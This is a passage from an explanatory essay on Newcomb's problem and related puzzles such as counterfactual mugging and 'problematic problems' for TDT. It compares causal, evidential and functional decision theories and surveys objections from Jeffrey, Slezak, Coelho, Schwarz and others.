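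Wolpert and Benford are right that you can't combine a skilled predictor with a choice that is statistically independent of the prediction. But two-boxers don't usually claim this independence. Neal replies that Realist's game leaves out the defining feature of Newcomb's problem, that the predictor has some skill. Your choice can be correlated with the prediction without influencing it, and causal decision theory considers only the influence. Nozick had made a similar point about readers who thought two-boxers were trying to outwit the predictor. Two-boxers expect to leave with only $1,000 and still think that taking both boxes is best.

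The case of a program also suggests that the disagreement doesn't come from missing details. We can specify every step: Omega copies the code, runs the copy, fills the box or leaves it empty, and then runs the original. Someone who knows all this can still ask whether to hold the contents of the box fixed when comparing the two choices.

### Whether there is anything to decide

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher whose work did much to establish EDT, came to believe that Newcomb's problem isn't a decision problem (Slezak 2005, *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*). In 1983 he had described it as a rock on which Bayesianism, the approach to belief and choice that he favoured, might founder. In a 2004 book he compared it to M. C. Escher's staircase, which seems to climb continuously but leads back to where it began. He thought that people facing the problem have too much evidence about how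 their acts correlate with the contents of the box to see themselves as deciding anything.

This argument is most persuasive when Omega is nearly perfect. The evidence becomes much weaker as Omega's accuracy falls, yet CDT and EDT still disagree until it drops to 50.05 percent. It is hard to believe that you can't make a decision just because somebody can guess it slightly better than chance.

Slezak offers a more exact diagnosis, modelled on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false"). He reduces the problem to two statements, that I choose the opposite of whatever the demon predicts and that the demon predicts whatever I choose. Together they imply that I choose the opposite of whatever I choose. That is a contradiction, but the first statement describes Ismael's device and is not part of Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer hopes to do exactly what the demon predicted, and a two-boxer would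 take both boxes whatever the prediction was.

Slezak also proposes a way to build the demon. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity that begins around 400 milliseconds before a person is aware of deciding, and a computer could use that signal to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal objects that less than half a second between prediction and choice leaves no time to think, and the problem is supposed to test what careful thought would recommend.

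Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, reject the set-up for a different reason. They argue that the problem contains an endless regress and so poses no well-formed question. Slezak, who is sympathetic, explains that on their view the puzzle involves an infinitely long proposition that nobody could understand. But when the player and the predictor are both programs, the player's instructions need not be long. They can mention the predictor without spelling out everything it will calculate, and both programs can finish running.

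A recent version of the objection concentrates on what the player knows. The blogger Thiago Coelho had already argued, in *against newcomb* (2025), that anyone who thinks they are in Newcomb's problem should think again. In *Newcomb's problem is incoherent* (2026), he lists four assumptions that he says cannot all be true:

1. You know that the predictor is accurate.
2. You know that you will do whatever you think best.
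3. You know which choice you think best.
4. You don't know what the predictor predicted.

Suppose you conclude that taking one box is best. You then know from the second and third assumptions that you will take one box, and from the first that the predictor expected this. So you know that the million is in the opaque box, which contradicts the fourth assumption. Coelho says that taking both boxes now seems best. If you had started by favouring both boxes, you would have worked out that the opaque box was empty.

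The four assumptions conflict, but the player doesn't need to satisfy them all at once. The third is false until the player decides, because a player who is deliberating doesn't yet know which choice they think best. After deciding, the player can infer the prediction, which makes the fourth false. Newcomb's problem requires only that the player not learn the prediction before deciding. Neal would also question the second assumption as a claim about players in general. If everyone were perfectly rational and knew it, everyone would make the same choice, and predicting it would take no skill.

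Coelho's argument changes only slightly if Omega can make mistakes. A player who has settled on taking only the opaque box would be nearly certain that it is full, and would still be tempted to take the $1,000 as well. But that temptation comes from treating the contents of the box as fixed while reconsidering the choice, as CDT recommends. A player who follows EDT would see a change of mind as strong evidence that the box is empty, and so would stay with one box. A player who follows CDT would have favoured both boxes from the start, and working out that the opaque box is probably empty would give them no reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

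## What problems with Omega show about decision theories

Decision theorists mainly use Omega to test theories of choice. They imagine agents who face the same problem and differ only in the theory they follow, then compare the agents' winnings. In Newcomb's problem, if Omega is right 99 percent of the time, agents who follow EDT or LDT take one box and average $990,000, while agents who follow CDT take both and average $11,000. Decision theorists agree on these figures but dispute whether earning less shows that following CDT is a bad way to choose.

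### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Yudkowsky argues in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* that "rational agents should WIN", where winning means getting whatever the agent values, including other people's happiness. Two-boxers usually answer that Omega just happens to favour irrational people. Yudkowsky replies by describing two beings that really would favour certain people. One rewards people with a particular gene, whatever they choose. The other rewards people who describe their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order, but gives nothing to someone who makes the same choice for another reason. Omega, by contrast, gives the million to anyone it expects to take one box, whether they decide by evidential decision theory, superstition or anything else.

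A problem is *fair* if its payoffs depend only on what an agent does or would do, and not on the reasoning behind it. If Omega left the box empty for everyone who followed LDT, we could learn nothing about LDT's advice from their low payoffs, because no choice of theirs would have filled the box.

James Joyce had already written a reply for the two-boxer, which Yudkowsky quotes at length. In it, Rachel takes the $1,000 and doesn't get the million, while Irene refuses the $1,000 and does. Rachel explains that she is the type who takes the money and that the predictor knew this, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. She admits she would like to be Irene's type, but in Joyce's words she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

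Yudkowsky answers that the only thing to envy in Irene is her choice. She has no special gene or talent, and Rachel could have made the same choice. His definition of rationality includes never envying someone else's "mere choices".

Rachel, who takes both boxes, wants to be compared with Irene, who takes only the opaque one, as if the opaque box held the same amount for both of them. Rachel always wins that comparison, because she leaves with $1,000 more than Irene would, whatever the box contains. Yudkowsky's answer is, in effect, that Omega filled each person's box by predicting what that person would choose. Both are right about the facts, so the winnings can't settle the argument. Someone first has to decide whether the contents of the box are part of the problem, which the test holds fixed, or part of the result, which it compares.

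### Agents that can change themselves

Both sides agree that you should precommit to one-boxing if you can do so before Omega makes its prediction, because precommitting causes Omega to fill the box. Yudkowsky, who was working on self-modifying AI, points out that a program with access to its own source code can do this easily. An AI that followed CDT and foresaw Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself to take one box. If it expected Newcomblike problems without knowing their exact form, it would have to turn itself into an agent that generally does well on them. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that describes such an agent from the start.

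CDT recommends the rewrite only to influence future predictions. Suppose Omega examines the AI's code on Monday and the AI first thinks of rewriting itself on Tuesday. The rewrite can no longer cause Omega to fill the box, so CDT advises against it. An LDT agent would take one box in either case.

A two-boxer can also accept the rewrite without giving up CDT. If somebody offered you a fortune to take a pill that ruined your arithmetic, you might be wise to take it, but your sums would still be wrong afterwards. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory*, distinguishes useful dispositions from rational choices and holds that decision theory is only about the choices. The comparison with arithmetic is limited, because we can check a sum independently, whereas the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is a mistake at all.

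An AI that learns by trial and error may never switch to taking one box, even where a far-sighted AI would. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that keep updating their estimates of each action's reward and increasingly choose whichever action looks best. In its version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. The predictor knows how often the program takes one box and fills the opaque box with that same probability. Always taking one box earns 10 a round, and always taking both earns 5. But whatever the program's current habits, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a program never stops trying both actions, it can settle only on taking both boxes.

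### Counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, you don't know what is in the opaque box when you choose. In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov described a case in which you already know that you have lost.

Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega is asking you for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. You know that Omega is honest and can work out what you would have done. You will never meet it again, and your answer will have no other effects.

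Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After the coin lands tails, paying only costs you $100. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have committed to paying by signing a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing, but Nesov has you learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

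Omega doesn't have to be perfect for the policy of paying to be the better one before the toss. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability *q*, whether you are a payer or a refuser. A payer receives the $10,000 on heads with probability *q* and loses $100 on tails, which comes to 5,000*q* − 50 dollars. A refuser receives the $10,000 only if the coin lands heads and Omega makes a mistake, which is worth 5,000(1 − *q*) dollars. Paying is better when

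5,000*q* − 50 > 5,000(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 0.505.

At 90 percent accuracy, the payer expects $4,450 and the refuser $500. The threshold follows the same formula as the one for Newcomb's problem.

The theories divide differently here than they do over the boxes:

| | Newcomb's problem | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Take both boxes | Refuse |
| EDT | Take one box | Refuse |
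| Updateless theories | Take one box | Pay |

In counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent refuses to pay because paying causes nothing good. An EDT agent also refuses, although it takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where doing so is evidence that the opaque box contains the million dollars. When Omega asks for payment, the agent already knows that the coin landed tails, so paying isn't evidence of anything good. An updateless agent pays because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned how the coin fell.

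Counterfactual mugging tests whether you should choose by the probabilities you have now or by the ones you had before you learned how the coin landed. MacDermott and colleagues treat this as a separate question from whether to reason causally, evidentially or functionally, which gives six theories. Their updateless version of CDT takes one box, because Omega's prediction depends causally on the policy the agent adopts. It would also pay Omega in counterfactual mugging for the same reason. But it still betrays an identical twin in a prisoner's dilemma, since adopting a policy has no effect on the twin.

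One of Nesov's readers made paying Omega seem more natural with a story about a lottery. A company has two $100 tickets left, one of which wins $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would feel that they owed Bob $100. Other readers objected that you will go on living next to Bob and want him to do you such favours in future. Nesov's problem excludes such reasons, and they may account for much of the feeling that you should pay Bob. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings from someone who would not have paid him back.

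An updateless agent that pays Omega must also consider beings it has not met. Another reader imagined a box from which either Omega or No-mega will emerge. No-mega gives you $10,000 if you would have refused to pay Omega, and asks you for nothing. If No-mega emerges with probability *p*, a payer expects 4,950(1 − *p*) dollars and a refuser expects 10,000*p*, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 0.33. Once Omega appears, an ordinary agent can ignore No-mega, but an updateless agent must still use its earlier probability, which it may have had little basis for choosing.

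### Whether you know how the coin landed

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, which appeared on LessWrong in August 2025, argues that someone who pays in counterfactual mugging doesn't accept a certain loss. FDT, or functional decision theory, is the member of the LDT family in which you consider what would happen if your decision procedure gave each possible answer. The post compares counterfactual mugging with waking up in one of two identical rooms, chosen by a coin toss. A box in the room contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should open it, since doing so is worth $4,950 on average. There is no point in asking what you should do *given* tails, because you can't tell how the coin landed. The post claims that you can't tell in counterfactual mugging either, because if the coin had landed heads, Omega would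 have simulated you, and a simulated Omega would have told the simulated you that it was tails.

The post uses the same argument to answer a case from the philosopher Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she expected you to take Right. She left a note saying that she did. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking Left, even though you know you will burn. The post's answer is that you might be the simulation, in which case taking Left leads the predictor to leave that box empty, and the real you can take it and save $100.

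Readers tested this defence by changing the predictor's method. One argued that if she had studied your brain without running a copy of it, FDT would still recommend Left, but you would have no reason to think you were a copy. Another reader denied that FDT recommends Left. The note reveals the prediction, so a player could always prove it wrong by doing the opposite, as with Ismael's box with the two lights. MacAskill would have to specify how often the predictor leaves notes, and whether they are true, before anyone could work out the best policy.

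Bentham's Bulldog rejects the simulation defence because the simulation might have no experiences, or might not care about the real person. The same objections arise for Aaronson's solution to Newcomb's problem. The defence is also awkward for supporters of FDT, because the case may no longer separate FDT from CDT. If you have an even chance of being the simulation and you care about the real person, you should pay Omega under CDT too, since your payment may cause the real person to receive $10,000. Nesov required only that Omega can compute what you would do, and an updateless agent pays however Omega computes this.

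### Two ways of counting

FDT's supporters often argue that agents who follow it end up better off. Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, doubts this in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), arguing that which agents do better depends on how you count. He had refereed a paper by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that defended FDT, and the journal rejected it.

Schwarz's main example is blackmail by someone who is very good at predicting who will pay. Suppose exposure would cost you $100,000 and the blackmailer wants $1,000. She approaches everyone who would pay and, by mistake, one in 200 of those who would not. Payers lose $1,000 each. Refusers, who follow FDT, lose only $500 on average, because most are never blackmailed. But among people who have received her demand, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $100,000. Schwarz thinks we should compare people who face the same choice,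 however they came to face it. For someone who has already received the demand, he writes, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that he can't prove this comparison is the right one.

The average over everyone matters to an engineer designing an agent without knowing what it will meet. Schwarz accepts this, but says he would build an agent that follows CDT and has different desires. If the agent is proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, CDT will recommend refusing, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. The agent would still take both of Omega's boxes, but this doesn't trouble Schwarz because he thinks such problems practically never arise. His proposal changes what the agent wants, so it doesn't settle what someone without that pride should do. It does show that resisting blackmail isn't an advantage unique to FDT.

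In another of his examples, FDT makes its followers' lives worse. You are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. You also believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT tells you to have children. People who follow CDT don't have them, and are happier. A defender of FDT might call this unfair, because your existence depended on your father's decision and not on yours. But when Omega uses a simulation, the million also depends on the simulation's choice and not on yours.

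### Problematic problems

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post from May 2012, challenges the idea of fairness using timeless decision theory (TDT), an earlier member of the LDT family that Yudkowsky developed. In the post, Omega sets out the usual two boxes and tells you that it has already simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. Omega put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent took one box, and left it empty if the agent took both.

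A TDT player reasons that the simulation will choose as they do, so they take one box and get $1,000,000. A CDT player takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT player can also take both, after working out that the simulation took one. If Omega put almost $1,000,000 in the transparent box, players who took both boxes would get nearly twice as much as the TDT player.

In the post's second problem, you may take one of ten closed boxes. Omega has run simulations to find the box that a TDT agent is least likely to take, or the lowest-numbered one if there is a tie, and has put $1,000,000 in it. The TDT agent can do no better than pick at random. All ten boxes then tie, so the money goes into box 1, and the agent has a 10 percent chance of finding it. Anyone else can work this out and take box 1.

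Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, uses a similar set-up to prove that no decision procedure can guarantee the choice that looks best by the agent's own probabilities. In his version, Omega looks at how likely you think you are to take each of *n* boxes, and puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box whose probability is no more than 1/*n*. At least one box must qualify. You can work out which box Omega chose, yet by your own estimate you have at most a 1/*n* chance of taking it. Hoang's Omega treats all players alike, whereas the Omega in the 2012 post uses a TDT agent's choices to set the prizes for everyone.

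The post argues that its problems are at least as fair as Newcomb's, because the reward depends on which boxes you take, not how you decide. Some readers disagreed. One imagined an agent called TDT-prime, identical to TDT except for an irrelevant difference, such as a comment in its source code. TDT-prime could tell that it was not the simulated agent, take both boxes and collect $1,001,000. This reader concluded that Omega was in effect penalizing TDT by name. But Omega could simulate TDT-prime next time, and agents that acted differently over every trivial difference might stop cooperating with each other in a prisoner's dilemma.

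Another variant treats the two theories more evenly. Omega tosses a coin and simulates a CDT agent on heads or a TDT agent on tails. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes, so on heads the opaque box is empty. The simulated TDT agent takes only the opaque box, so on tails it is full. Real TDT players average $500,000 and real CDT players $501,000. The CDT player comes out ahead only because TDT agents take one box. If TDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would always be empty and everyone would get $1,000.

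### Who decides what is fair

LDT agents can also do worse than a CDT agent when there is no predictor. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* describes a tournament in which 99 LDT agents and one CDT agent play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The LDT agents cooperate because nearly everyone they might meet reasons as they do, and the CDT agent exploits them by defecting. Arbital calls this an arguable counterexample to the claim that LDT does better, on a problem that CDT counts as fair.

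Schwarz thinks there is no neutral definition that would settle such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Schwarz argues that if "depends" means that behaviour is evidence about the outcome, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means what CDT's supporters mean by it, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box.

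*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to Bentham's Bulldog, defends the restriction to fair problems by symmetry. For every being who pays a million dollars to followers of CDT, we can imagine another who pays a million to followers of FDT. If we give the two equal weight, they cancel out. The post applies the same argument to predictors who mislead the agents they simulate, and concludes that only fair problems make a difference.

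This works well for Newcomb's problem. The reversed Omega is the No-mega, which rewards two-boxing. FDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes from the No-mega, so followers of either theory get $1,001,000. FDT therefore does better than CDT when Omega rewards one-boxing and equally well when the reward is reversed. A two-boxer can still object, as one reader of the post did, that Omega punishes people for making the most useful choice, but can't point to a reversed Omega that makes up for the loss.

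The argument does not resolve the first problem in the 2012 post. In that problem's mirror image, Omega simulates a CDT agent and leaves the opaque box empty because that agent takes both boxes. TDT players know that their choice has no connection with the simulation's, so they also take both boxes, and everyone leaves with $1,000. CDT does better than TDT in the original problem and ties with it in the mirror image, so CDT stays ahead when both versions get equal weight. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* would still rule the problem out, because it allows Omega to simulate only the player's own actions, but symmetry gives no reason to adopt that rule here.
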